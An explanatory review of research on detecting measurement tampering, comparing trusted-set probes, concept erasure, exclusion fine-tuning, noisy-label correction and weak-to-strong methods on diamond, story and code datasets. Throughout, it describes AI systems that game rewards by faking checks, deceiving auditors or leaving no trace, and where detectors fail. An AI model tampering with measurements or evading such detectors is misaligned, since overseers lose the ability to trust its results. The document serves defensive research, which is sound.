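| How do researchers measure success? | Real vs Fake AUROC | Attack success rate and clean accuracy | Accuracy on the group of inputs where the model does worst | Error rate on correctly labelled test data |

### Where the backdoor analogy holds

Roger and colleagues describe trusted-set fine-tuning as similar in spirit to the "classic and effective" backdoor defence. They also list several differences between tampering and the related task of finding poisoned examples in a training set.

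One difference between tampering and backdoors is how much of the input the clean data covers. In backdoor research, the defender's clean set, if there is one, comes from the same distribution as the unpoisoned data. A clean set of photographs includes blurred dogs and half-hidden aeroplanes in the usual proportions, so keeping the loss on it low preserves everything the model should still be able to do. With tampering, the trusted set covers only a small, easy part of the inputs. Backdoor repairs that push the weights far from their starting point are therefore risky, because they could erase what the model knows about elaborate programs without raising the loss on the trusted set.

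Backdoor labels and measurements also differ in how they relate to the truth. A backdoor trigger has no connection with the true class. If a sticker in the corner means "aeroplane" whatever the photograph shows, a model can predict the attacker's label from the sticker alone. Measurements match the truth unless they have been tampered with, and Roger and colleagues argue that a model can predict them well only if it represents the truth accurately. If they are right, a measurement predictor is more likely than a backdoored classifier to represent the truth on exactly the inputs where the label is wrong. Each input also has several measurements, and disagreement among them is a sign of failed tampering, whereas a poisoned image has only one label.

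They add that people plant the backdoors in research datasets, while tampering could arise naturally in training. This is a fair distinction between the two problems, but it applies less well to the datasets, since people designed the tampering in theirs too.

The analogy with backdoors is closest for two-stage fine-tuning, since trusted-only fine-tuning starts from a model with nothing to erase. Several backdoor results probably carry over there. Fine-tuning on clean labels changes a model little if it already fits them, and good results on clean data don't show that the repair worked. Quick relearning may be a bigger problem for tampering than for backdoors. To recover its backdoor, a repaired classifier needs new triggered images, which an attacker may never supply. But a system trained to get positive measurements produces new fake positives by itself, and a predictor that keeps learning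 from the system's results will train on them.

The finding that rare poisoning is harder to remove may not apply to tampering. The explanation for it depends on whether images with one repeated trigger form their own cluster, but tampering can take many unrelated forms. Tampering also has no direct equivalent of attack success rate, which researchers can measure by adding a known trigger to any image, because no standard edit turns an honest program into a successful fake.

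### Retraining the last layer against shortcuts

Waterbirds is a standard test for shortcuts. A classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The training set has 3,498 and 1,057 images in the two groups where bird and background match, but only 184 and 56 in the two where they clash, so the background alone gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time. Researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four groups the classifier handles worst.

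Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used a simple repair:

1. Train the whole network on all the training images in the ordinary way.
2. Throw away its last layer, which turns the network's 2,048 features into a prediction.
3. Take a small held-out set with equal numbers from all four groups, and compute the features of each image with the rest of the network frozen.
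4. Fit a new last layer to those features, with a penalty that drives the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
5. Repeat the fit ten times on different balanced samples and average the weights.

With about 500 balanced images, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group is in training, fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent, because the background helps on most images.

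The repair works because the network had learned to recognise birds even while it relied on backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network without any images in which the bird and background clashed. Its accuracy on its worst group was only 38.4 per cent, but rose to 94 per cent when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

They also varied which parts of the network they trained:

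| Training | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All training images, no repair | 74.9 |
| All training images, then a new last layer on balanced images | 92.9 |
| Matching images only, no repair | 31.9 |
| Matching images only, then a new last layer on balanced images | 89.9 |
| Pretrained network, then a new last layer on balanced images | 88.7 |
| Pretrained network, fine-tuned as a whole on balanced images | 89.3 |
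| All layers from scratch on balanced images | 35.6 |

The method in the second row resembles probe retraining in the tampering setting, and the method with 89.3 per cent resembles trusted-only fine-tuning. Both work well on Waterbirds. Even the network that had never seen a clashing image recovered, although the balanced set in that test had at most 224 images, because the smallest of the four groups has 56. On Waterbirds, the choice of method matters much less than having a few counterexamples and a pretrained network.

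The gains were smaller on some other data. On pairs of sentences where words such as "no" and "never" tend to go with contradictions, worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9 to 74.7 per cent. A new last layer can only reweight features that the network already has. In a test on images with a digit above a car or truck, a network trained from scratch on images where the digit always matched the vehicle kept little usable information about the vehicles. With a new last layer, it did about as well as a network trained only on digits and given the same treatment, which got 61.4 per cent.

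### What happens without the clashing images

A small calculation shows what the clashing images contribute. Suppose the last layer receives a bird feature, which is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and a background feature, which is +2 for water and −2 for land. The layer adds the two and predicts "waterbird" if the total is positive.

If every bird in the clean set appears on its matching background, the layer can use either feature. Suppose the bird feature is 1 for a waterbird, the background feature is 2 for water and −2 for land, and training penalizes the sum of squared weights. The smallest weights that give a waterbird on water a score of 5 are 1 for the bird and 2 for the background (1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5). A waterbird on land then scores 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3 and is classified as a landbird.

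If the set has equal numbers from all four groups, the best weight for the background is zero. Any other weight raises the scores of some images and lowers those of others by the same amount, and the lower scores increase the cross-entropy loss more than the higher scores reduce it.

In the tampering setting, every example in the trusted set has a label that matches the truth. Roger and colleagues point out that methods which give extra weight to counterexamples can't be applied directly, because there are no known tampered examples to weight.

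The tampering metric is easier to do well on than worst-group accuracy, however, because a detector that mixes the truth with the aggregate can still rank examples correctly. If the truth replaces the bird and the aggregate replaces the background, a real positive scores 1 + 4 = 5 and a fake positive scores −1 + 4 = 3, so the real positive still ranks higher.

The type of penalty can determine whether the truth gets any weight. Kirichenko and colleagues penalised the absolute sizes of the weights instead of their squares. In this example, the solution with the smallest penalty would then have a weight of 0 on the truth and 2.5 on the aggregate. Both examples would score 5, so the AUROC would be 0.5. A penalty that removes redundant features is useful when the clean set has counterexamples, but it may remove the truth when there are none.

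The two settings also differ in how the network learned its features. The Waterbirds labels are correct on every training image, so the bird predicts the label better than the background does, and ordinary training favors learning about birds. A measurement predictor trains on the measurements themselves. The aggregate always matches these labels, but the truth differs from them on every fake positive. Training therefore favors representing the truth only if that helps predict the measurements. On the tampering stories, the predictor evidently did represent the truth, although the trusted-set probe still ranked pairs backwards.

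### Fewer labels, but still the right ones

Last-layer retraining originally needed a set labelled with both the bird and the background, but later work reduced this labelling effort. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) removes the need for such a set. It sets aside some ordinary training images and gives more weight to those on which the first network has a high loss, which tend to be the ones where bird and background clash. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports results close to the original method's while using no background labels and less than 3 per cent of the held-out class labels. Its best version uses disagreement between the network and a copy from earlier in training to choose which images to label.

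These savings depend on correct labels for the difficult images. When a Waterbirds network has a high loss on a duck on grass, the label "waterbird" is right, and giving that image more weight corrects the network. When a measurement predictor has a high loss on a fake positive, it may have detected that the diamond is gone. That example is labelled 1, so giving it more weight would train the predictor to ignore what it detected. Asking people to label the cases where two models disagree would not help either if people can't judge those cases.

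### Correcting noisy labels with a few trusted ones

Research on noisy labels starts with a situation that looks more like tampering: a large set of labels, some of them wrong, and a small set known to be right. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, used the trusted examples to estimate how often each class gets each wrong label. They called their method the Gold Loss Correction. With two classes, success and failure, it works like this:

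1. Train a classifier on the untrusted labels, errors included.
2. Run it on the trusted successes and average its predicted probability of the label "success". Suppose the average is 0.9.
3. Do the same for the trusted failures. Suppose the average is 0.3.
4. Train a new model on all the data. For each untrusted example, convert the new model's probability of a true success, *s*, into the probability that the *recorded* label is "success", and compute the loss from that.

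The conversion is

*q* = 0.9*s* + 0.3(1 − *s*) = 0.3 + 0.6*s*.

If 66 per cent of a group of similar examples carry the label "success", the model fits them best when *s*, its estimate of the share of real successes, satisfies 0.3 + 0.6*s* = 0.66. It therefore learns that 60 per cent are real successes.

The conversion also reduces the penalty when the model disagrees with a wrong label. Suppose the model is fairly sure that an example is a failure, with *s* = 0.05, but the example is labeled "success". Without the conversion, the penalty is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. With it, *q* is 0.33 and the penalty is about 1.1. On trusted examples, the model trains on *s* directly.

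The correction worked very well when Hendrycks and colleagues corrupted labels at random. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they treated 5 to 25 per cent of the labels as trusted and corrupted the rest anywhere from not at all to completely. The average error was 6.9 per cent with the correction, 29.4 per cent after training only on the trusted labels, and 42.6 per cent after training on all the labels without a correction.

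The gain was smaller when the noisy labels came from a weak classifier that was right 40 per cent of the time. When 1 per cent of the labels were trusted, the error was 26.9 per cent with the correction and 28.3 per cent without it. The researchers suggest that these labels, though often wrong, were not strongly biased in any direction.

### Why the correction misses tampering

The estimate in steps 2 and 3 assumes that the trusted failures are a fair sample of all failures. On the diamond programs they are not, because all of them are plain failures that the checks register correctly. A classifier trained on the untrusted measurements would give trusted successes a probability of "all checks positive" close to 1, and trusted failures a probability close to 0. The conversion becomes

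*q* = 1 × *s* + 0 × (1 − *s*) = *s*,

which changes nothing. The method would conclude that the untrusted labels contain no errors and would train an ordinary measurement predictor.

The real error rate is far from zero, since about one in six of the untrusted programs that lose the diamond has positive measurements.

Even the correct rate would not help separate real positives from fakes. With it, the conversion is *q* = 0.17 + 0.83*s*. If the model can predict the measurements perfectly, *q* should be 1 for every real positive and every fake one. The model then fits both with *s* = 1, and the AUROC is 0.5. The same conversion applies to every example, so it can change the scores but not their order. To separate the two groups, a correction would have to account for some inputs being more likely than others to have a wrong label.

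### Error rates for individual examples

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates this for reward models, which score a language model's responses and are usually trained on feedback from people or other models. Some feedback is more reliable than the rest. Nearly everyone will reject a response that schedules a meeting for 2 PM when the user asked for 10 AM, but people may disagree about whether practical advice is better than sympathy.

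For each input *x*, a small network predicts two error rates: μ(*x*), the chance that a good response gets a bad rating, and ν(*x*), the chance that a bad response gets a good rating. To train the network, the researchers use the predicted rates to correct the noisy feedback, then compare the result with the clean feedback. They measure the difference by optimal transport, the smallest total distance needed to move one set of points onto another. The distance between two examples depends on how much their labels differ and how far apart their inputs are in a language model's representation.

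The reward model then trains on a corrected loss. Let ℓ₁ be the usual loss if the true label is "good" and ℓ₀ the loss if it is "bad". The corrected losses are

- for a recorded "good": ((1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀) / (1 − μ − ν)
- for a recorded "bad": ((1 − μ)ℓ₀ − νℓ₁) / (1 − μ − ν)

With μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.3, a response that is really good gets a "good" rating 90 per cent of the time and a "bad" one 10 per cent of the time. Its average corrected loss is

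0.9 × (0.7ℓ₁ − 0.1ℓ₀)/0.6 + 0.1 × (0.9ℓ₀ − 0.3ℓ₁)/0.6 = ℓ₁,

which is the loss that a correct label would have given.

Pan and colleagues tested this on three public datasets, keeping 5 per cent of the feedback clean and simulating errors in the rest. The table gives R², the share of variation in the true labels that the reward model explains. R² is negative when the model does worse than always predicting the average.

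| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Gold Loss Correction | 0.076 | 0.422 | 0.702 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all examples | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| TrainRef, the best earlier method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Individual error rates clearly help, although the version with one rate also had to use the same rate in both directions, which may partly explain why it did worse. The better reward models also produced safer language models. Qwen3-8B scored 0.794 for safety on one set of harmful requests when trained with CleanRM, and 0.665 when trained with the uncorrected reward model.

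The method's formulas require μ + ν to be less than 1 for every input, and tampering can violate this. If someone has fooled all the checks, the checks come out positive whether or not the diamond is there, so μ = 0, ν = 1 and the denominator is zero. No correction can extract the truth from a label that would have been the same either way. If tampering works 90 per cent of the time, the correction exists but multiplies the losses by ten, so small mistakes in the estimated rates have large effects.

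The rates are also hard to estimate. The proof that the estimates approach the true values assumes that almost every noisy input has clean examples with both labels close to it. Pan and colleagues can satisfy this approximately because their clean feedback comes from the same data as the rest. But a trusted set for tampering has no correctly labelled failure near an elaborate fake. The most similar trusted examples may well be successes, in which case the method would estimate that the positive label is reliable.

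### Whether people could make counterexamples

Counterexamples to the background shortcut are easy to get, because anyone can see that a duck on grass is a duck. For tampering, Roger and colleagues leave counterexamples out of the trusted set because people may be unable to build a convincing fake that they still understand, and because the label would have to come from an additional check that could also be fooled.

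Because of the second reason, a counterexample may not rule out every wrong rule. If an expert finds that the diamond is gone in a program with three positive checks, the label 0 rules out the aggregate but not ARC's human simulator, which here would be the rule "all three checks are positive and the expert is satisfied". The counterexample is still useful, because the remaining wrong rule is longer and the truth may now be easier to learn.

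Roger and colleagues propose that people create partial tampering, which fakes some of the measurements but not all, to supply data for methods that look for inconsistent measurements. They think people could probably do this even where a complete fake is too difficult. A system trained to get positive results will rarely produce such data by itself, because it has an incentive to leave no evidence.

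Partial fakes could also go into the trusted set, where they would eliminate some wrong rules:

| Staged program, diamond gone | Shine | Hardness | Printed contents | Wrong rules it eliminates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves a shiny object | yes | no | no | "The shine check is positive" |
| Leaves a rock and rewrites the shine check | yes | yes | no | The same, "the hardness check is positive" and "most checks are positive" |
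| Leaves a rock and rewrites both other checks | yes | yes | yes | All of these and "all checks are positive" |

Only the last program is a counterexample to the aggregate. The aggregate is correctly 0 for the other two, so a model that predicts it perfectly still fits every label.

Partial fakes may still make the aggregate harder to learn than the truth. In the software dataset, a model can fit the trusted labels by following a single test, which took 5 bits in the earlier illustration, while judging correctness took 30. If the trusted set included functions that pass some tests and fail others, in enough combinations, the model would have to follow every test. With ten tests, that would take 50 bits, so judging correctness would be the shorter rule.

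They also suggest training a system to tamper on purpose, by relaxing the penalty for inconsistent measurements, in a separate environment where tampering does little harm. This could produce more varied fakes than people would think of. It doesn't supply the labels, so it would be most useful where developers can check the outcome directly. One example is programming tasks with hidden tests, where every solution that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones is a correctly labelled fake positive.

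A detector trained on those fakes would have to recognise tampering in tasks without hidden tests. The work on dummy backdoors gives some reason to think it could, but that work's success probably depended on the known and unknown backdoors being similar inside the model. Fakes that rewrite a test file may have little in common with fakes that deceive an auditor.

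## Using the untrusted data together with the trusted set

People may struggle to build convincing fakes, but if a developer's system has tampered, the untrusted set already contains some, though nobody knows which they are. The 20,000 untrusted programs in each diamond training set include about 8,000 real positives, 2,000 fake positives, 7,000 programs with every check negative and 3,000 with mixed results. Trusted-only fine-tuning uses none of these programs and trains on 5,000 simple ones instead.

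The untrusted programs are informative even without ground truth. Their text shows the model what elaborate actions look like, and a mixture of positive and negative checks suggests that something interfered with at least one of them. Roger and colleagues tested four techniques that use this information:

| Technique | Examples used in the final step | What the model learns to predict | AUROC on diamonds |
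|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for evidence of tampering | Trusted, and untrusted with mixed measurements | Whether the measurements agree | 0.93 |
| Dirtiness probing | Trusted positives and untrusted positives | Whether the example is trusted | 0.91 |
| Probing after concept erasure | Trusted, after an edit based on untrusted activations | The aggregate | above 0.89 |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | All | Each measurement, and the aggregate except on untrusted positives | 0.89 |

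All four techniques start from the measurement predictor. The three probing techniques freeze it and fit a new linear probe where the model predicts the aggregate, while exclusion fine-tuning keeps training the whole model. The 0.93 and 0.91 come from an analysis of score thresholds. Daniels and colleagues cite 0.95 for the first technique, so small differences between the rows mean little.

### Probing for evidence of tampering

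This technique relies on failed tampering. If someone removes the diamond and fools only one check, the results disagree, and the developer knows that something is wrong without knowing the ground truth. The probe learns to separate such cases from trusted ones:

minimise over φ: E[ BCE( *M*(*x*; θ, φ), *z* ) ], with (*x*, *m*) drawn from *T* and *U*ᵐⁱˣ.

θ stands for the frozen weights of the predictor, φ for the new probe and *U*ᵐⁱˣ for the untrusted examples with mixed measurements. The label *z* is 1 if all measurements agree and 0 if they don't. On the diamonds dataset, this gives 5,000 examples with label 1 and 3,000 with label 0. The hope is that the model represents successful fakes much like failed ones, so that the probe gives them low scores too.

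Every example labelled 0 is untrusted and every example labelled 1 is trusted, so a probe could fit the labels by detecting elaborate code, which real positives contain too. Adding the 7,000 all-negative untrusted programs, with label 1, would penalise a probe for doing this. Roger and colleagues found that this version worked about as well on the diamonds, which suggests that the probe had learned something more specific than elaborate code. It didn't work on the stories. Adding the untrusted positives also failed, probably because it labels every successful fake as untampered.

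The standard version was the best technique on the stories and the text properties dataset. It did worse than the simple baselines on function correctness, where 45 per cent of the untrusted functions pass some tests and fail others because of ordinary mistakes, so mixed results are a poor sign of tampering.

Disagreement can also mislead when someone other than the AI interferes. Suppose a burglar tries to loop a camera's footage and the AI stops the attempt. The diamond is safe, but the signs of tampering are much the same as in a successful fake. Roger and colleagues see no way to tell the two apart with this approach. They also acknowledge that some kinds of tampering might leave no evidence even when the tampering fails.

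### When the model predicts what the auditor will notice

The variant of the stories in which the text states whether the auditor will find evidence of tampering exposed a more serious weakness. The statement should make evidence easy to detect, but it broke the probe. The labels show why:

| Example | Did anyone tamper? | Will the auditor find evidence? | Label for the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | no | no | 1 |
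| Untrusted, mixed measurements | yes | yes | 0 |
| Real positive | no | no | none |
| Fake positive | yes | no | none |

The rules "nobody tampered" and "the auditor will find nothing" both fit the training labels. A probe that follows the second rule gives real and fake positives the same score, because the auditor by definition doesn't notice a successful fake. The trusted set has the same ambiguity, but between a different pair of rules.

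As described earlier, training a model that had not first learned to predict measurements avoided most of the damage. Roger and colleagues point out that a passage that reveals whether tampering will be noticed is unrealistic. But a capable predictor might infer on its own what the overseers would find, since that helps it predict their measurements.

### Dirtiness probing

Dirtiness probing looks for examples that seem unlike the trusted ones. The probe learns to tell trusted positives (label 1) from untrusted positives (label 0), and examples with a negative measurement are left out. On the diamonds data, the probe trains on 2,500 trusted positives and 10,000 untrusted positives, a fifth of which are fake.

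Real and fake positives in the untrusted set all have label 0, so a probe that predicted these labels perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.5 at separating them. The technique works only if the probe is less sure that real positives are untrusted. Suppose one group of similar programs contains 50 trusted and 200 untrusted examples, while another contains 5 trusted and 195 untrusted. The best prediction for each group is its fraction of trusted examples, which is 0.2 for the first and 0.025 for the second. If the real positives are mostly in the first group and the fakes mostly in the second, the probe will rank most real positives above most fakes.

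The technique fails if honest successes are stranger than fake ones. For example, an honest program might protect the diamond with a long series of unusual actions, while a fake replaces one function with a line of ordinary code. Roger and colleagues try to limit this problem by reading activations where the model predicts the aggregate, because strangeness there is more likely to concern the measurements. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for rare inputs, whereas this technique can learn from thousands of untrusted examples, although it has no labels that separate real successes from fake ones.

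### Probing after concept erasure

Retraining a probe on the trusted set can fail because the activations already contain a direction for the aggregate, and the new probe may simply find it again. Probing after concept erasure removes that direction first:

1. Average the predictor's activations over the untrusted positives, and separately over the untrusted examples with at least one negative measurement.
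2. Subtract the second average from the first to get a direction, *d*.
3. Remove from every activation its component along *d*.
4. Train a probe to predict the aggregate on the trusted set, using only what remains.

Step 3 replaces an activation *v* with *v* − ⟨*v*, *n*⟩*n*, where *n* is *d* scaled to length 1. After this, no linear probe can recover the aggregate across the data used to compute *d*. A probe that still separates trusted successes from trusted failures must use something else, hopefully the truth.

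A simplified case with two numbers per activation shows when this should work. The first number is +1 or −1 for the aggregate, and the second is +1 or −1 for the truth. A real positive is (1, 1), a fake positive is (1, −1), and a negative is (−1, −1). If a share *f* of the untrusted positives are fake, the untrusted positives average (1, 1 − 2*f*) and the negatives average (−1, −1), so *d* points along (1, 1 − *f*). The erasure leaves only the perpendicular direction, (−(1 − *f*), 1). Along it, real positives score *f*, negatives score −*f*, and fakes score −(2 − *f*).

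| Fakes among untrusted positives | Real positive | Negative | Fake positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| 20%, as in the diamond training data | 0.20 | −0.20 | −1.80 |
| 1% | 0.01 | −0.01 | −1.99 |

The fakes are always easy to separate, but the probe has to learn from the trusted examples which end of the line means "success". When there are few fakes, the trusted successes and failures almost coincide, so a little noise could reverse the probe and make it rank the fakes highest. With no fakes, *d* points equally along the truth and the aggregate, and the erasure removes the only difference between trusted successes and failures.

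Real activations have far more dimensions, but the experiments fit this picture. When Roger and colleagues varied the ratio of fakes to real positives in the diamond data, probing after concept erasure did best when the ratio was high. The tampering and dirtiness probes stayed accurate at every ratio tested. Since developers don't know the ratio in advance, Roger and colleagues suggest combining techniques with different strengths, such as concept erasure and the tampering probe.

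Erasing the direction that a trained linear classifier uses for the aggregate, instead of the difference between the averages, did not work.

### Exclusion fine-tuning

Exclusion fine-tuning tries to make the model's prediction of the aggregate depend on the truth alone. The model keeps learning to predict the individual measurements on all the data, but it learns to predict the aggregate only on trusted examples and untrusted negatives. It therefore gets no further practice at connecting successful tampering to a positive aggregate. (The main text describes the exclusion the other way round at one point, but the appendix and the reasoning both require leaving out the untrusted positives.)

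The intended result depends on which of the two circuits described earlier the model uses. If the model computes the aggregate directly from the truth, training on the trusted examples keeps reinforcing that connection, while the connection from joint tampering to the aggregate can weaken. If the model instead combines separate predictions of the measurements, no connection weakens.

An ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method, weakens this explanation. Roger and colleagues removed the part that trains individual measurements on untrusted positives, which is supposed to keep the tampering clues connected to the individual measurements and away from the aggregate. The AUROC on the diamonds was 0.90 without this part and 0.89 with the full method.

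The remaining training data are the trusted examples and the untrusted negatives. In this mixture, every program with elaborate actions has an aggregate of 0, including the 3,000 with signs of failed tampering. The model may learn that such signs predict a 0, which is close to what the tampering probe learns. Nobody has tested this, and it would not explain why exclusion fine-tuning did poorly on the stories, which also contain failed tampering. Exclusion fine-tuning also brought no clear improvement on the other two datasets.

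### Choosing a threshold

To discard suspicious examples from training, a developer has to turn scores into decisions. With the two bell curves described earlier, the lower of which represents the fakes, Roger and colleagues aimed to let through 5 per cent of the fakes. In a bell curve, 5 per cent of the values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so the threshold is

mean of the lower curve + 1.645 × its standard deviation.

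Measured against the ground truth, the tampering probe missed 3.8 per cent of the fakes and the dirtiness probe missed 3.5 per cent.

The threshold also discards some real positives. Roger and colleagues don't report how many, but we can estimate the share by assuming that both curves have a standard deviation of 1. An AUROC of 0.93 then puts the means about 2.09 apart. The threshold is 1.645 above the fakes' mean and so 0.44 below the real positives' mean, which cuts off about 33 per cent of the real positives. From 8,000 real and 2,000 fake positives, the developer would keep about 5,360 real ones and 100 fakes, reducing the fakes' share of the positive examples from 20 per cent to less than 2 per cent.

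The same calculation gives a loss of only 8 per cent with an AUROC of 0.985, the figure from the 2025 rerun. A modest gain in AUROC can therefore keep a lot of good data.

A cruder option is to discard a fixed percentage of the lowest-scoring examples. Roger and colleagues think this might be enough in practice. They accept missing some fakes in a single pass, as long as detection improves over time and eventually drives tampering to zero.

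### Two detectors that learn to disagree

The method of Daniels and colleagues, called ACE, uses the untrusted inputs but ignores their measurements. The model has two outputs, *p*₁ and *p*₂, which learn to give different answers wherever the trusted labels allow it:

1. Train both outputs to match the trusted labels.
2. For each example in an untrusted batch, compute (1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂, the probability that the first output says "no" and the second says "yes".
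3. Select the examples with the highest values, up to a share that the developer assumes in advance.
4. On those examples only, train the first output towards 0 and the second towards 1.

An example with *p*₁ = 0.6 and *p*₂ = 0.9 has a value of 0.36 and is a good candidate. One with *p*₁ = 0.95 and *p*₂ = 0.97 has a value of about 0.05, so the outputs can keep agreeing on it. The method therefore amplifies small existing differences between the two outputs. To avoid amplifying noise, Daniels and colleagues start with a share of zero and raise it gradually.

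In most of their experiments, someone has to use a few labels from the new data to decide afterwards which output learned the intended rule. This step is unnecessary with tampering, because the truth is always 0 where it disagrees with the aggregate. The first output is therefore the detector.

ACE doesn't need mixed measurements, so Daniels and colleagues suggest that it could help against a system skilled enough never to leave traces of a failed attempt.

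The method needs a good guess at the share of fakes. The paper assumes at least 10 per cent, which is roughly the true share in its data, but a developer wouldn't know that share. On other datasets, an assumed minimum of 50 per cent gave poor results when the true share was lower. The paper proposes raising the assumed share until the loss on held-out data clearly worsens, but its cut-off for "clearly" was chosen using information about the correct answers. The two outputs can also learn to disagree about something irrelevant, as long as both still fit the trusted labels.

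### Many weak labels and a few good ones

Another way to use untrusted labels is two-stage fine-tuning, which trains the model on them first and then corrects it with better labels. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a fixed budget between the two kinds of label. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks, first with labels from a much smaller model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, and then with correct ones. They set hypothetical prices of $1 for a correct label and 10 cents for one from the smaller model.

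They found three regimes:

- **Up to about $64**, it was best to buy only weak labels. The budget didn't cover enough labels of either kind to finish training, so the larger number won.
- **From about $256 to $512**, a mixture was best. There was enough money for the weak labels to teach the model most of what they could, and a few correct ones then added more than further weak ones.
- **From about $1,024**, it was best to buy only correct labels.

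These figures are averages over five tasks. A comparison of methods on three of the tasks gave similar results, with a less sharp boundary at the top:

| Budget | Accuracy, weak then correct labels (%) | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy with two examples in each prompt (%) | Accuracy when the model's uncertainty guides labelling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60 | 100% | 63 | 60 |
| $65 | 70 | 100% | 75 | 70 |
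| $257 | 77 | 90% | 77 | 79 |
| $1,025 | 82 | 30% | 84 | 82 |
| $4,097 | 87 | 0% | 88 | 87 |

The shares are for the first method and are percentages of labels, not of the budget. With a $257 budget, 90 per cent weak labels means roughly 1,220 weak labels for $122 and 135 correct ones for $135, so the developer spends about half the money on each kind.

More capable models needed fewer correct labels. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, 256 or even 1,024 correct examples did not reliably bring out what the 8B model knew, but they brought out most of what a 70B version knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92 per cent with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, though OpenAI's later training of that model may have made the test unusually easy for it. The trend is still encouraging for small trusted sets, because today's models are much stronger than any of these.

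However, the experiments leave out the main difficulty of tampering. Mallen and Belrose drew the correct labels from the same tasks as the weak ones, so some of them contradicted the weak labeller's mistakes. A trusted set for tampering contains no such corrections, and the developer can't buy them at any price if people can't judge the elaborate cases. The measurements may cost almost nothing, so the developer would have plenty of cheap labels and a limited supply of good ones. This differs from the mixed regime because the good labels never correct the cheap ones.

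### When the errors have a pattern

Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether weak labels are usable. The aggregate measurement is wrong on only 10 per cent of the untrusted diamond programs. If those errors were random, most labels in any group of similar programs would be right, and a model could learn the correct rule from the majority. But with tampering, the label is right on every real positive and wrong on every fake one, so collecting more labels never adds a correct one to a group of similar fakes.

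The small model's mistakes in the budget experiments also have some pattern, because some questions are harder for it than others. But that model had no incentive to favour bad outcomes. A system rewarded for positive measurements does, so training will produce more of the bad outcomes that are wrongly measured as good.

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, analyse the difference mathematically for a linear model. If the weak labels are only noisy, enough of them lead to the right answer. With three times as much added noise as the correct labels already have, for example, the total noise is four times as large and the developer needs about four times as many labels. If the weak labels are biased, part of the error never goes away:

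error ≥ (*b*² + η²*s*²) / (1 + η)².

- *b*² is the squared bias of the weak labels.
- *s*² is the squared bias of the strong model before fine-tuning.
- η sets how firmly training holds the model near its starting point.

The full bound has another term, which is never negative. With η = 0, the model inherits the labels' bias. Holding it near its starting point helps only a little. If *b*² = 0.04 and *s*² = 0.25, the best choice is η = 0.16, and the bound is still 0.034. Collecting more labels doesn't lower this limit, because the number of labels doesn't appear in the formula.

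Somerstep and colleagues have the strong model rewrite the labels before training on them. In one test, they wanted a model to answer like a pirate. The weaker Falcon 7B got the style right but named the wrong actor when asked about a film. GPT-3.5, given other weakly labelled examples in its prompt, answered the same question in the same style and named the right actor. The examples showed what kind of answer was wanted, and GPT-3.5 supplied the facts.

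This would help with tampering only if the examples convey "say whether the diamond is there". If every label in the prompt matches the checks, the strong model could just as well infer "say whether the checks are positive".

Asking people to label the cases where a model is least certain raised accuracy from 77 to 79 per cent at $257 in the budget experiments, but it can fail for a related reason. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) uses a two-feature example to show that this method fails when a misleading cue usually agrees with the right answer. The model learns the cue and is then confidently wrong where the two disagree, so people aren't asked to label those cases. A good measurement predictor would likewise give a successful fake a probability near 1.

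### Whether tampering is an easier special case

Training a strong model with labels from a weaker supervisor is called weak-to-strong generalisation, a term from a 2023 OpenAI paper. Researchers hope the strong model will use what it already knows to become more accurate than its supervisor. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a post by the creators of the tampering benchmark, argues that detecting measurement tampering is an easier version of this problem.

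In general, a weak supervisor can be wrong for any reason, including honest confusion. In the special case, the measurements are sufficient to determine the answer unless someone tampers with them, so tampering is the only source of error. The post identifies two properties of such errors that a detector could use.

Failed tampering may leave evidence, which is the basis of the tampering probe. The measurements also agree for different reasons in real and fake positives. Roger and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined reasoner who understands only how the predictor works on trusted examples. The reasoner watches the predictor compute the first measurement and has to guess the others. On a real positive, it recognises the step that computes whether the diamond is there, so it expects the other measurements to be positive too. On a fake one, an unfamiliar computation makes the first measurement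 positive, so the reasoner can't tell what the others will be.

Methods for the general problem have less information to use. They typically assume that the truth is especially prominent inside the model, so that rewarding confident or consistent answers will bring it out. According to the post, however, "what people think" may be more prominent in a model trained on human text, and it can be just as consistent. OpenAI's researchers found no method that reliably improved results. Mallen and Belrose also tried OpenAI's confidence technique, and it did no better than plain fine-tuning at any budget, and sometimes slightly worse.

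The four datasets give the argument some support. The benchmark's creators judge that only the diamond and story datasets have both properties, and the new techniques worked best on those two. The text dataset lacks evidence from failed attempts, and the function dataset may lack both. But the predictors were also much weaker on the text and function datasets, which could explain the difference just as well.

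The post calls these properties "somewhat fuzzy" and offers no definition precise enough to determine whether a given dataset has them. A developer therefore can't check in advance whether a new problem belongs to the easier kind.

### Training against a detector

Detecting tampering is usually a means of preventing it. One of the benchmark's creators describes a scheme for this in the comments on the post. People would read a report of everything an AI did and the effects, such as changes to a codebase or a bank balance. Their ratings would be the reward, and a detector would lower the reward whenever the AI tampered with any part of the process.

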